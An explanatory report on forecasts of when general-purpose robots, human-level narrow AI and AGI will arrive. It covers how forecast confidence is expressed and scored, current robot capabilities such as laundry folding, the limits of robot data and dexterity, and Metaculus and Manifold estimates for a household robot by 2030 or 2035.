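# When general-purpose robots, human-level narrow AI and AGI are expected: forecasts for 2025 to 2035 and how confident they are

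## What is being forecast, and what does a stated confidence mean?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics for 2025 to 2035 mostly concern three milestones. The first is the arrival of a commercially viable general-purpose robot, a machine that does many different physical tasks in places nobody prepared for it, without reprogramming or remote control, and that people buy for the work it does. The second is human-level narrow AI, which matches a stated human standard (typical, professional or best) on one task or in one field, such as chess or translation. The third is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or beats humans across most tasks. Forecasting websites, expert panels, surveys of researchers, company heads and individual roboticists have published dates or probabilities for at least one of these milestones.

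General-purpose robots, human-level narrow AI and AGI depend on different things, so progress on one may do little for another. A narrow system needs only one skill, and if that skill concerns text or images, a company can run the system on a server and sell it the same day. AGI needs breadth, so a system that beats every living mathematician but cannot keep a set of accounts would not qualify. A general-purpose robot needs hands that grip, batteries that last, a price somebody will pay and enough safety to work next to a child. Part of the difficulty is that robots do well at many tasks people find hard but badly at tasks people find effortless, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* gives the example of a robot that can walk through a fire and lift several hundred pounds of debris,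 yet struggle to tie a shoe.

The events overlap under some definitions, because forecasters disagree about what AGI has to include. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and its authors checked, lists eight definitions. Some forecasters require AGI to do every human task, others only the work a person could do remotely at a computer. A date for AGI is also a date for a very capable robot under the wider definition, but has no bearing on robots under the narrower one.

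### One chore and four thresholds

People forecasting the same event may have different milestones in mind. A capability is demonstrated when a machine does a task at least once, usually on film. It is reliable when the machine does the task nearly every time under conditions nobody arranged. Other milestones are a product going on sale and coming into wide use. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between an AGI capability existing, companies deploying it, and society measurably changing. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. The gaps between milestones can be long or short. American manufacturing as a whole became more productive only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The gaps for robots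 will presumably be more like those for electricity, because robots have to be built and shipped.

Laundry folding crossed the first threshold long ago and is now around the next two. Pieter Abbeel, a professor at Berkeley, spent years teaching a robot to fold a towel, according to Michigan Public (2022). Cloth is hard for robots to handle because it has no fixed shape for them to memorize and no single correct place to grasp, as the robot maker Figure explains in *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*. Figure's own humanoid picked up, folded and stacked towels in an August 2025 video, which Ngo (2025), in *US humanoid robot folds laundry with human-like precision for first time*, described as a first for a robot with multi-fingered hands.

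Films of this kind leave out a lot. LG's home robot CLOiD folded a towel for reporters in January 2026. According to Popular Science, it took 30 seconds, a human handler had already laid out the towel, and the robot could not have fetched it from a hamper.

Reliability is harder to establish, because a success rate means little without the conditions it was measured under. *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), from the American company Sunday, proposes that robot makers always publish the rate together with the range of objects and rooms it covers and the extra training each new site requires. In one of the company's experiments, engineers trained a folding model on a small set of in-house examples, without first training it on broad data. It succeeded in 96% of trials in familiar settings and 14% in unfamiliar ones. With the full broad training, the model succeeded in every trial in both settings. Each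 figure comes from 50 trials. Because both models did well in familiar settings, a film shot in the company's own rooms would have looked much the same for either.

The finished version folded 778 of 785 garments in unseen homes, or 99.1%, at a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds each. The count excluded socks and underwear, and Sunday's own annotators graded the results. The last few percentage points make a large difference over a full basket. If failures are independent, a robot with a 99.1% success rate per garment folds twenty garments without a failure about 83% of the time. At 95%, the rate that the company Physical Intelligence reported for T-shirts and shorts, it does so about 36% of the time. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, gives the 95% figure and adds that the rate fell to 75% on harder items such as jeans.

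Other companies publish figures in the same region, all their own:

- Gobano, a French start-up, claims 99.5% success over an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, folding nothing but white towels at 68% of a human worker's throughput, as Popular Science reports.
- Dyna Robotics claims that 99% of more than 200,000 towels, folded for ten commercial clients over three months, passed a quality check, according to Rivière and Denain.
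- Sunday claims that its robot Memo worked without remote control for 99.8% of its task time in 20 homes in autumn 2026, as 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, relates. That covered 121 folding sessions and 1,860 garments.

Each of these percentages measures something different. The last is a share of time, so it doesn't measure how many shirts were folded badly. Folding is also only part of doing the laundry. Dyna counts 79 steps and 13 decisions in one cycle of washing, drying, folding and shelving. It says its newest robot can do this work unaided for up to an hour, according to 世界新聞網's *北加華人新創推出「洗衣服」AI機器人 會洗衣、烘乾、折毛巾*.

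Weave Robotics began selling Isaac 0, a stationary laundry-folding robot, in February 2026 for $7,999 or $450 a month, before it could work reliably on its own. The company paired it with remote human oversight, an arrangement that eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* describes as increasingly common in the industry. Its mobile successor, Isaac 1, which Weave planned to ship from autumn 2026 at about the same price, may also need a person to look through its cameras and finish the job, according to New Atlas' *$8,000 robot is ready to take over all laundry and bed-making duties*. A forecast of "a laundry robot on sale by 2026" would therefore have been correct, but it would have misled anyone who took it to mean a robot that does the laundry by itself.

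Sales figures can mislead in the same way, because a robot can sell without being commercially viable in the sense above. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* notes that most buyers of humanoid robots today want them for research or marketing, since most of the machines cannot yet do much useful work. The Chinese company AGIBOT took more than 5,500 rental orders in three months, but PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* says the early demand came from corporate events, retail promotions and livestreams.

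Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are the benchmark for wide use. Rivière and Denain put their combined market at $10 billion, and folding robots are nowhere near that. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated basic laundry folding "validated in lab", the third of their five stages. Counting Sunday's robots in twenty homes would probably raise the rating one stage, to a pilot.

A folding robot would still be a narrow system even if every home had one. A general-purpose robot has to do many different tasks without human control, and at present companies often give up one of these abilities to get the other. Tau Robotics cleans homes in San Francisco with eight humanoids that vacuum, mop, make beds and load dishwashers, but TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco* explains that human operators steer them in real time.

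### The forms a forecast takes

Forecasters commonly use five forms to express confidence. The examples in the table are invented.

| Form | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by a fixed year | 30% by the end of 2030 | Where the other 70% lies: 2031, 2060 or never |
| Year for a fixed probability | 50% by 2034 (the median date) | The spread: the forecaster may be sure of 2033 to 2035, or think 2028 and 2070 quite possible |
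| Median with quartile range | 2032, with quartiles at 2029 and 2038 | The shape of the earliest and latest quarters, including any chance of "never" |
| Conditional forecast | 50% by 2031 if investment keeps growing | How likely the condition is |
| Bare date | "By 2030" | The confidence itself |

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a repeated survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), presents several of these forecasts together. The experts it surveyed gave, on average, a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would match a scenario it calls "rapid". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027", but gave no probability. Sam Altman of OpenAI said AGI would "probably" come during Donald Trump's second term, which could mean 55% or 95%. Elon Musk gave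 a probability of roughly 100% that AI would exceed all human intelligence combined by 2030. Readers can compare the 23% with Musk's 100%, allowing for the different events, but turning Amodei's date into a probability would be guesswork. Reading it as a median date is common, but that is also a guess.

Readers of conditional forecasts can easily forget to multiply by the probability of the condition. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving this century and says that, if it does, the median date is 2040. Her probability of AGI by 2040 is then half of 60%, or 30%. Her unconditional median is the later year by which her conditional probability reaches about 83%, since 60% of 83% is about 50%.

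A range from a group is easy to misread because it measures disagreement between people, whereas a quartile range from one forecaster measures how unsure that person is. For example, LEAP asked its experts how likely AI was to substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics) by 2040. The highest quarter of answers were at least 81%, and the lowest quarter were 30% or less. The members of a panel could also all give the same median year while each remained very unsure about it.

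### From quartiles to probabilities

To compare a forecaster who gives dates with one who gives probabilities, somebody has to convert. Take the invented quartiles from the table and read them as year-ends: 25% by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2032, 75% by the end of 2038. The simplest method is to draw straight lines between the three points. For a year t between two known dates t₁ and t₂, with probabilities P₁ and P₂:

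P(t) = P₁ + (P₂ − P₁) × (t − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The end of 2030 is one year into the three-year period from 2029 to 2032, which gives 25 + 25 × 1/3, or about 33%. The end of 2035 is three years into the six-year period from 2032 to 2038, which gives 50 + 25 × 3/6, or 62.5%.

This calculation supports nothing more precise than "about a third" for 2030 and "a bit over 60%" for 2035. The forecaster committed herself only to a probability between 25% and 50% for 2030 and between 50% and 75% for 2035. The more exact figures come from assuming a straight line between her dates, which also implies, implausibly, that her yearly chance drops from about 8 points to about 4 the day after the median date. If "2029" and the other two dates meant the start of the year, the estimates would rise to about 42% for 2030 and 67% for 2035. The method can't be used outside the quartiles, so for 2027 we can say only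 "under 25%".

### Scoring a forecaster

A single outcome can almost never prove a probability wrong. If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, her forecast may still have been sound, so forecasters have to be judged on many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write each probability as a number between 0 and 1, subtract it from the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), square the difference, and average over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Say that seven out of ten events happen:

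- Someone who said 70% every time scores (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.
- Someone who said 50% every time scores 0.25.
- Someone who said 90% every time scores (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25.

The overconfident forecaster does no better than the one who said 50% each time, because squaring the errors penalizes confident misses heavily. Squaring also means that a person who believes 70% gets the best expected score by saying 70%. The person who said 70% each time was perfectly calibrated but had no idea which events would happen. Someone who gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 10% to the three that didn't would do better, scoring 0.01.

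AGI and the first general-purpose robot will each arrive at most once, so there is no set of ten similar events against which to check a stated confidence. If one forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, another gives it 40%, and it doesn't arrive by then, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, but that difference is weak evidence of who understood the question better. One can score the same people on smaller, nearer-term questions and hope the skill carries over. Sarma and colleagues are doubtful. They write that the field has few resolved forecasts to check against, and that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about something without precedent.

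### Who answers, and what an error costs them

Forecasting platforms combine answers from large numbers of volunteers. Metaculus scores its users on accuracy, while users of prediction markets such as Manifold trade on the outcome. Users lose points, standing or a stake when they are wrong, so they revise their forecasts quickly when news arrives. This incentive is weaker for distant events, since a trader who bets on 2035 ties up the stake until the question resolves. Sarma and colleagues add that a few rich participants can move the price in a thinly traded market, and that some have an interest in AI companies. Platforms also need resolution criteria, the written conditions for judging whether the event has happened. These tend to describe something narrower and easier than what most people mean by AGI, which probably makes the forecast dates earlier.

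The organizers of a panel such as LEAP choose its members. For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. Members answer questions monthly and explain their reasoning. As questions resolve, the institute can see who was accurate, so members risk damaging their forecasting record but have little else at stake.

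One-off surveys reach more researchers, sometimes thousands, and organisers can repeat the questions to track how opinion in the field changes. But usually nobody scores the accuracy of each respondent's forecasts. The people who reply may also be more enthusiastic about the technology than those who don't, and their answers vary with the wording of the question.

People who name a date in public risk their reputation, but they may also gain from being optimistic. A company head who promises a robot for next year may attract investors and staff now and face only some embarrassment later. A roboticist with nothing to sell lacks that incentive, but their forecast can still be hard to interpret. Benjie Holson of Robust AI thought home robots were 15 years away when he published a set of tests for humanoids in September 2025. Robots were passing them within months, as Scientific American's *He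 built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* recounts. But Rivière and Denain put the average success rate of Physical Intelligence's robots on Holson's tasks at about 52%, which is good for a demonstration but too low to be useful in a kitchen. If by "home robots" Holson meant machines that people rely on, these results don't refute his forecast. His 15 years may still turn out too long or too short, and he gave no probability for either.

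## What can robots do now, and what keeps them from general use?

Robots now earn money by moving goods through places that people have laid out for them, but hardly any finish a household chore alone. The survey that Rivière and Denain wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 covers both settings, with ratings for five industrial tasks, six household tasks and three in navigation. They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control. Most industrial robots at work today fall outside that definition, because they repeat a script or follow an operator. For each task Rivière and Denain took whichever robot did it best, humanoid or not. They looked at its success rate, its speed, its cost and its transfer, meaning how well it copes with objects and places absent from its training. They then assigned the task to one of five stages:

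- **Early research:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, within a small area or a limited role.
- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, with proven value and acceptable safety and quality.

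Only warehouse picking and underwater inspection had reached production. Food delivery and carrying passengers through large buildings were at the pilot stage, and no household task had advanced beyond laboratory testing. The table gives the findings for seven of the fourteen tasks.

| Task | Stage | Success rate | Speed next to a person | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking | Production | Over 99% | About equal | Thousands of object types, in a fixed workspace |
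| Parcel sorting | Validated in lab | 95% over one hour | 4 times slower | Not shown |
| Laundry folding | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts, 75% on jeans | 5 times slower on towels, at least 10 on jeans | 50 new garments in a new home |
| Bedroom tidying | Validated in lab | No rate; first tries often fail | Slow, no exact figure | New homes and objects |
| Kitchen cleaning | Significant limits in lab | No robot does the whole task | From 40% slower to over 4 times slower | New homes, for some steps |
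| Cooking | Early research | Unclear | 2.5 times slower on a sandwich | Not shown |
| Furniture assembly | Early research | No rate | No figure | Not shown |

These success rates are not equally reliable. The picking rate comes from interviews with roboticists about machines in daily use, while the parcel rate comes from a single uncut hour of video.

Robots can pick items in warehouses largely because the warehouse is set up to suit them. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that handles items as different as books and bags of sweets, works in a zone closed to people, hardly moves around and alerts a worker when it can't handle an item. Factories can create the same conditions for harder tasks. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed.

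A kitchen is much less predictable. Figure's humanoid can load a dishwasher, add detergent and start it, but it doesn't handle cutlery, and nobody has tested such robots on dried-on food or a nearly full machine. The best furniture-assembling robot, at Berkeley, positions one type of plank while a person drives the screws. Navigation has come further because a robot can still cross a room when it is 10 cm off course, whereas a gripper that far off would miss a glass.

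Rivière and Denain don't regard slowness as the main obstacle. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as a person, but a warehouse robot can work twenty hours a day, and slow laundry folding doesn't matter to a family that is out all afternoon.

The best figures have improved since February. The American start-up Generalist released GEN-1, a model that learns a new task from about one hour of robot data and succeeds up to 99% of the time on some tasks, according to Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026). Elite Robots (2026), which supplied robot arms for the work, claims more than 1,800 block stackings and more than 200 box foldings without human intervention. After n successes in a row, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, the limit is about 0.17% for stacking blocks and 1.5%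 for folding boxes, and both limits apply only to the test conditions. According to The Robot Report, Generalist concedes that GEN-1 can't do every task and that some tasks need more than 99% success to be useful.

Stanford's AI Index, by contrast, found that humanoids still fail at about 88% of household tasks, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. This is consistent with the 99% success rate that Sunday measured for folding in unseen homes, because companies publish figures for the tasks their robots do best, while an average over many chores includes those that robots can barely start.

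### From camera image to movement

Most of the manipulation results above come from robot foundation models, which engineers train on broad data before adapting them to a task. A common kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in camera images and an instruction and puts out movements. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, is a recent example. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how it works:

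1. **Choosing the next step.** A planning network turns a broad instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into a short one such as "open the fridge door". A person can also supply the short instructions.
2. **Picturing the result.** An image generator can draw what the robot's cameras should show shortly afterwards. This supplies details that the words leave out, such as how to grip the handle. The generator makes a new picture after four seconds, or sooner if the instruction changes.
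3. **Combining the inputs.** Up to four cameras supply current and recent images. A network with about four billion parameters, which Google had already trained on images and text, combines them with the instruction, the positions of the robot's joints and a note of the speed and quality wanted.
4. **Generating a movement.** A smaller network called the action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 successive commands for the joints. On most of the company's robots, 50 commands make up one second of movement.
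5. **Moving and looking again.** The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands while the model works out the next batch from newer images. A conventional controller drives the motors towards each target position.

The model learns all this from recordings of robots at work. During training, engineers adjust its parameters θ to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over the recordings:

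log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t)

Here o is the recent images and joint positions, C is the instruction and other context, and a is the movements that came next in the recording. π_θ is the probability the model gives to those movements. Training makes the recorded movements as likely as possible given o and C.

The random start in step 4 matters because there is often more than one good way to move. Suppose half the recordings show a gripper passing to the left of a cup and half show it passing to the right. A model that predicted the average would steer into the cup, but one that starts from random numbers can settle on either side.

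Progress in language models does not automatically improve robots. Anthropic tested language models on robot arms and found that they did far better when supervising a vision-language-action model (VLA) than when controlling the arm directly. Even so, the pair performed somewhat worse than the VLA alone, except on tasks the VLA could not do by itself, where the strongest language models helped.

### Why engineers still fine-tune

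For a hard task, engineers usually fine-tune a VLA by training it further on recordings of that task. The broad training data mixes many robots, methods and levels of skill, and a model that imitates all of it will imitate the clumsy attempts too. A clumsy grasp is good enough for picking up a towel, but not for fitting a key into a lock at the right angle. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that additional broad training raised success rates even when engineers added only 5.6 hours of recordings of the task, but that the highest rates also required ample task-specific data.

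Physical Intelligence tried to make fine-tuning unnecessary by labelling each of its recordings with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. At run time the operators ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace, so the model can learn from poor recordings without copying them. To test this, the researchers trained eight models to fold laundry, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the data, with and without labels. Performance kept rising as they added worse data with labels, but could fall when the labels were left out.

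Ai and colleagues report that π0.7, a general model from Physical Intelligence, matches the company's fine-tuned specialists at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. But its training data included recordings of those specialists at work, and it did worse on all these tasks when the researchers left out the recordings from earlier models' tests. The general model therefore relied on good specialists that had already been built. Physical Intelligence announced that it had opened a trial service in October 2026 through which customers can upload data and fine-tune its models for their own robots, so it evidently still expects customers to need fine-tuning.

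### How far π0.7's skills transfer

Physical Intelligence tested whether its model π0.7 could transfer skills to new robots, new tasks and new rooms. In the new-robot test, the model folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its folding recordings came from other robots, mostly much smaller ones. It succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with these arms, controlled them remotely and succeeded in 80.6%. Operators of the small robot often tilt the gripper, but the model grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms. This is good evidence that a skill can transfer between robots. But the human operators were using unfamiliar equipment, so the result doesn't show that the robot folds as well as a person does by hand.

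Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0.7* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked a robot to do a new task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. With only that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then trained its planning network on those spoken instructions, and the robot could do the task alone about as well as with the coach. Nobody had to steer the arms to teach it, which could make new chores much less work to add, but a person still had to work out the steps.

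The air fryer was also not entirely new to the model. After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot closing one, plus some related material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much training data they can't be sure which tasks are unseen. They argue that this matters little in practice, since a robot that recombines old skills to do a new chore has still done the chore. That seems right for a buyer, but the uncertainty matters more to a forecaster because the model may do much worse on chores whose parts appear nowhere in the data.

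The researchers put the success rate at over 90% for many familiar tasks and at 60% to 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Sunday's folding result is for an easier problem, doing a familiar task in a new place. A general-purpose robot must handle both new tasks and new places, but so far robots have reached success rates a customer might accept only for familiar tasks in new places.

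All these figures come from the companies' own tests. As itcanthink explains in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, independent tests need expensive hardware or large simulations. One attempt, RoboArena, relies on volunteers to compare models, but some teams often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

### Twenty chores a day

Small failure rates add up over the steps of a chore, just as they do over a basket of laundry. Suppose that a chore has ten steps, that each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and that one failed step ruins the chore. The chore then succeeds with probability p¹⁰. For a home with twenty such chores a day, the results are:

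| Success per step | Success per chore | Failed chores a day | Days without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8 | Almost none |
| 99% | 90% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

With a 95% success rate per step, the robot would be a nuisance, and even at 99% someone would have to fix two chores every day. At 99.9% it would fail about once every five days, and it would need about 99.98% to fail only once a month. Longer chores are harder still. Dyna Robotics counts 79 steps in a full laundry cycle, which the robot would complete 45% of the time at 99% per step and 92% of the time at 99.9%.

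The calculation underestimates the reliability of a robot that notices a mistake and tries again. If it gets one retry at each step, with the same chance of success, a 95% step becomes a 99.75% step. A ten-step chore then succeeds 97.5% of the time, and failures in the home fall from eight a day to about one every two days. Recovering from mistakes may therefore help more than a few extra percentage points of first-time accuracy. In the parcel-sorting film, Figure's robot occasionally fumbled but soon recovered. But a retry can't fix a smashed glass or a burnt onion, which is part of why cooking is so hard to automate.

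Failures in a real home would also cluster. A robot that can't grasp one particular mug will fail with it every day, and its owner will soon wash that mug by hand. Predictable failures like this are easier to live with than the same number of random ones.

It is uncertain how reliable a robot must be for people to buy it. Rivière and Denain think a general-purpose robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000. They think the range of chores a home robot can do matters more than its success rate on each. People might accept two failed chores a day if each failure left a shirt unfolded, but few would keep a robot that spilled water on the kitchen floor that often.

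### Is there enough robot data?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, argues that robots will not gain skills as fast as chatbots gained language, because so little data exists for them to learn from. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he measures the shortfall by converting the text and images that companies use to train large vision-language models into time. The total is roughly 100,000 years, according to NYU's notice of one of his talks. A person reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would read about 13 trillion words in that time. GEN-1's training data covers 500,000 hours, or 57 years, which is less than a thousandth of Goldberg's figure.

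Goldberg proposes closing the data gap by putting robots to work first. Conventional engineering would make them good enough for a narrow, paying job, and their work would supply data for better models, which would let the robots do more jobs. He calls this a "data flywheel" in *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). He is also chief scientist of two robotics companies, so he has a stake in this approach. But the sums are encouraging. Ten thousand robots working twenty hours a day would record 100,000 years of activity in about twelve years, and a hundred thousand robots would do so in little more than one.

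More hours of robot data won't be enough if every robot sorts the same parcels. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth. The first version did far worse on new tasks, though both had the same amount of data. So a fleet of warehouse robots would close the gap in hours much sooner than the gap in variety.

People who expect data to be enough dispute that robots need anything like 100,000 years of it. A VLA starts from a network that has already learned from the internet what a fridge or a spoon is, so the robot recordings mainly have to teach it how to move. It can also learn some of that from videos of people doing chores. Speech recognition, image labelling and language processing all improved sharply once researchers dropped hand-built rules and trained large models on more data, and robotics may follow.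 When the Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with single-task specialists, the broad model did at least as well on nearly every task after fine-tuning. Generalist says in *GEN-1* that as it scaled up training for its earlier model, results on every new task it tracked improved together.

Simulation could give robots more practice, because a simulated robot breaks nothing and can run faster than real time, in thousands of copies. The company SkildAI trains its models in simulation across many body shapes, and its robots can adapt when a motor jams or a limb comes off. So far, simulation has worked better for teaching robots to move around than to handle objects. A simulated grasp doesn't teach a robot much about a real one unless the simulator gets the contact forces right, and cloth, food and cables are especially hard to model.

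The evidence favours the optimists' view that robots will keep improving, since training on larger and more varied datasets has kept improving results. It doesn't yet show how far the improvement will go. A robot whose success rate on new tasks rises from 60% to 80% may or may not reach 99.9%, and nobody has published results for new tasks near that level.

### Can a robot manage without touch?

Rodney Brooks, whose firms have built robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to factory arms, thinks that companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025), he objects in particular to Figure's and Tesla's plans to train humanoids on video of people using their hands, because video doesn't record what the hands feel.

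His argument starts with the past successes of machine learning. He points out that speech recognition learned from sound that engineers had first split into frequency bands suited to human hearing. Image recognition used networks whose layout copies part of the visual system, and language models work on text that software has cut into word-like pieces. In each case, people already had ways to record and transmit the signal. There is no comparable way to record, store and play back touch, so a learning system has nothing suitable to start from.

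Brooks then shows how much people depend on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 pressure sensors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and dropped matches and took four times as long, although she could still see. Brooks concludes that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from profitable deployment.

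The best evidence against the need for touch comes from robots that work without it. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, chose several of the tasks in his humanoid tests because he thought they would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots then turned a key and spread peanut butter using cameras alone. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do. The robots succeeded only about half the time across his tasks, so the lack of touch might explain some of the failures.

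Readers of the essay raised other objections. One mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk, and that her dexterity falls far short of what factory work or nursing requires. Another suggested that different sensors could replace touch, and Brooks agreed that they might, since he was criticising training on ordinary video alone. A third pointed out that sceptics had once made a similar argument about language, saying that a computer that had never seen a dog could not know what the word meant. Language models became fluent anyway. Brooks admits that their success surprised him, which is a reason to be less confident in his conclusion about hands.

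Much of the disagreement is about which tasks matter. Brooks gives the example of pulling the right object out of a bag without looking. Cameras can't help with that unless they are in the hand, and none of the results above comes from a task like it. Most folding and tidying happens in plain view, so a robot without a sense of touch could be useful in many homes. But it could not take over all manual work, which is what Brooks says humanoid makers promise.

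Human-like fingers may not be essential either. Every robot in the π0.7 experiments had simple two-fingered grippers. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry, so a robot that can do without them avoids a problem engineers have failed to solve for decades.

### Falls and remote operators

Walking robots are dangerous to stand near. They balance with powerful motors, and if one falls, its legs can swing hard into whatever is nearby. Brooks advises staying at least three metres from a full-sized humanoid when it walks. Small humanoids are a poor guide to the danger, because a robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it lands with about sixteen times the energy.

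A commenter who appears to work for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied that factories can keep humanoids in fenced areas, as they already do with other robots. The commenter said that new safety standards were being developed and that a robot able to work outside the fence was about two years away. Fences wouldn't work in a home, but a wheeled base with a low centre of gravity might help because it is harder to topple. Physical Intelligence's mobile robots have such a base, and Brooks expects future "humanoids" to move on wheels. Falling is an obstacle for robots with legs, but a general-purpose robot could do much of its work without legs.

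The last obstacle is that many robots still depend on people to steer them. 1X offers its humanoid robot Neo for $20,000 or $500 a month, but Neo did not appear to be working on its own in a company video of it watering plants that Rivière and Denain examined. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, with remote operators stepping in for many unusual situations.

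Remote control may be a stage on the way to autonomy, since every intervention produces a recording of how to recover from a failure. Physical Intelligence included such recordings in π0.7's training data. Remote control may also be affordable if robots need help only occasionally. At 99% success per step, the home with twenty chores a day would have two failures. If each took an operator ten minutes to fix, one person on an eight-hour shift could look after 24 homes, provided the failures didn't overlap. A robot that needs constant steering would require one operator per home, which would cost about as much as a cleaner.

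Better software alone won't remove all of robots' limits, because some are in the arms and grippers. The ten experts who folded shirts by controlling the industrial arms remotely still failed about one time in five, despite an average of 375 hours of practice at remote control.

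## How likely is a general-purpose robot by 2030 or 2035, according to forecasters?

Forecasts on Metaculus imply a chance of about 38% that somebody will develop a reliable, general household robot by the end of 2030, and 64% by the end of 2035. These percentages come from drawing straight lines between the dates in the combined forecast of 53 users as of November 2025, which had a median of August 2032 and quartiles at April 2029 and June 2038. Traders on Manifold, who bet with play money, were more optimistic. In December 2025 they gave a robot of the same description a 49% chance of arriving before 2030, while the Metaculus dates imply about 30%.

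### What the robot would have to do

The Manifold market, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, has detailed resolution criteria. It resolves "yes" if somebody, anywhere in the world, develops a robot before 1 January 2030 and there is public, credible evidence that it meets all of these conditions:

- It works autonomously in a variety of homes. It avoids obstacles such as furniture and pets, gets through doorways, hallways and multi-level spaces, copes with carpet, tile and hardwood, and handles fragile things safely.
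- It does at least five "complete chores" from a list of six: cleaning (such as vacuuming, sweeping, mopping, dusting and tidying), laundry (including sorting, washing, drying, folding, ironing and putting away), dishes (by machine or by hand), cooking (such as planning, preparing and serving meals), plant care (including watering, pruning and repotting) and pet care (such as feeding, grooming and cleaning up).
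- It learns the household's routines, follows specific instructions and responds to spoken and unspoken cues.
- Its results are consistently at least as good as most people's, and it takes no more than five times the average human time.
- Given full instructions, it fails at most 5% of the time on average. Any error that a person has to fix counts as a failure.
- It rarely causes accidents or damage, and it recognises dangers such as electrical hazards and fire risks.
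- Independent reviews, testimonials or good case studies from real homes show all this, along with highly satisfied users.

The market's creator makes the final decision and may consult experts.

No robot described so far comes close to meeting the whole list. To reach a 95% success rate on a ten-step chore with no second tries, a robot has to succeed at each step 99.5% of the time. For the 79 steps that Dyna Robotics counts in a laundry cycle, it has to succeed at each step 99.94% of the time. The condition about multi-level spaces would probably rule out most robots on wheels, which are otherwise the safer design for a home. The speed limit is easier to meet, since many robots already take less than five times as long as a person. A robot could also skip cooking, the chore robots are furthest from being able to do, if it did all five others.

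That last point depends on what "complete chore" means. If laundry counts as one chore, the robot has to iron. But if tasks like folding and vacuuming count separately, a robot could qualify by vacuuming, mopping, folding clothes, loading a dishwasher and watering plants, which is much closer to what robots do now. After Figure released a video of its Figure 03 humanoid, one trader wrote that ironing was the only laundry task still missing. Another replied that an edited promotional film is little evidence that the robot can do any of the tasks reliably.

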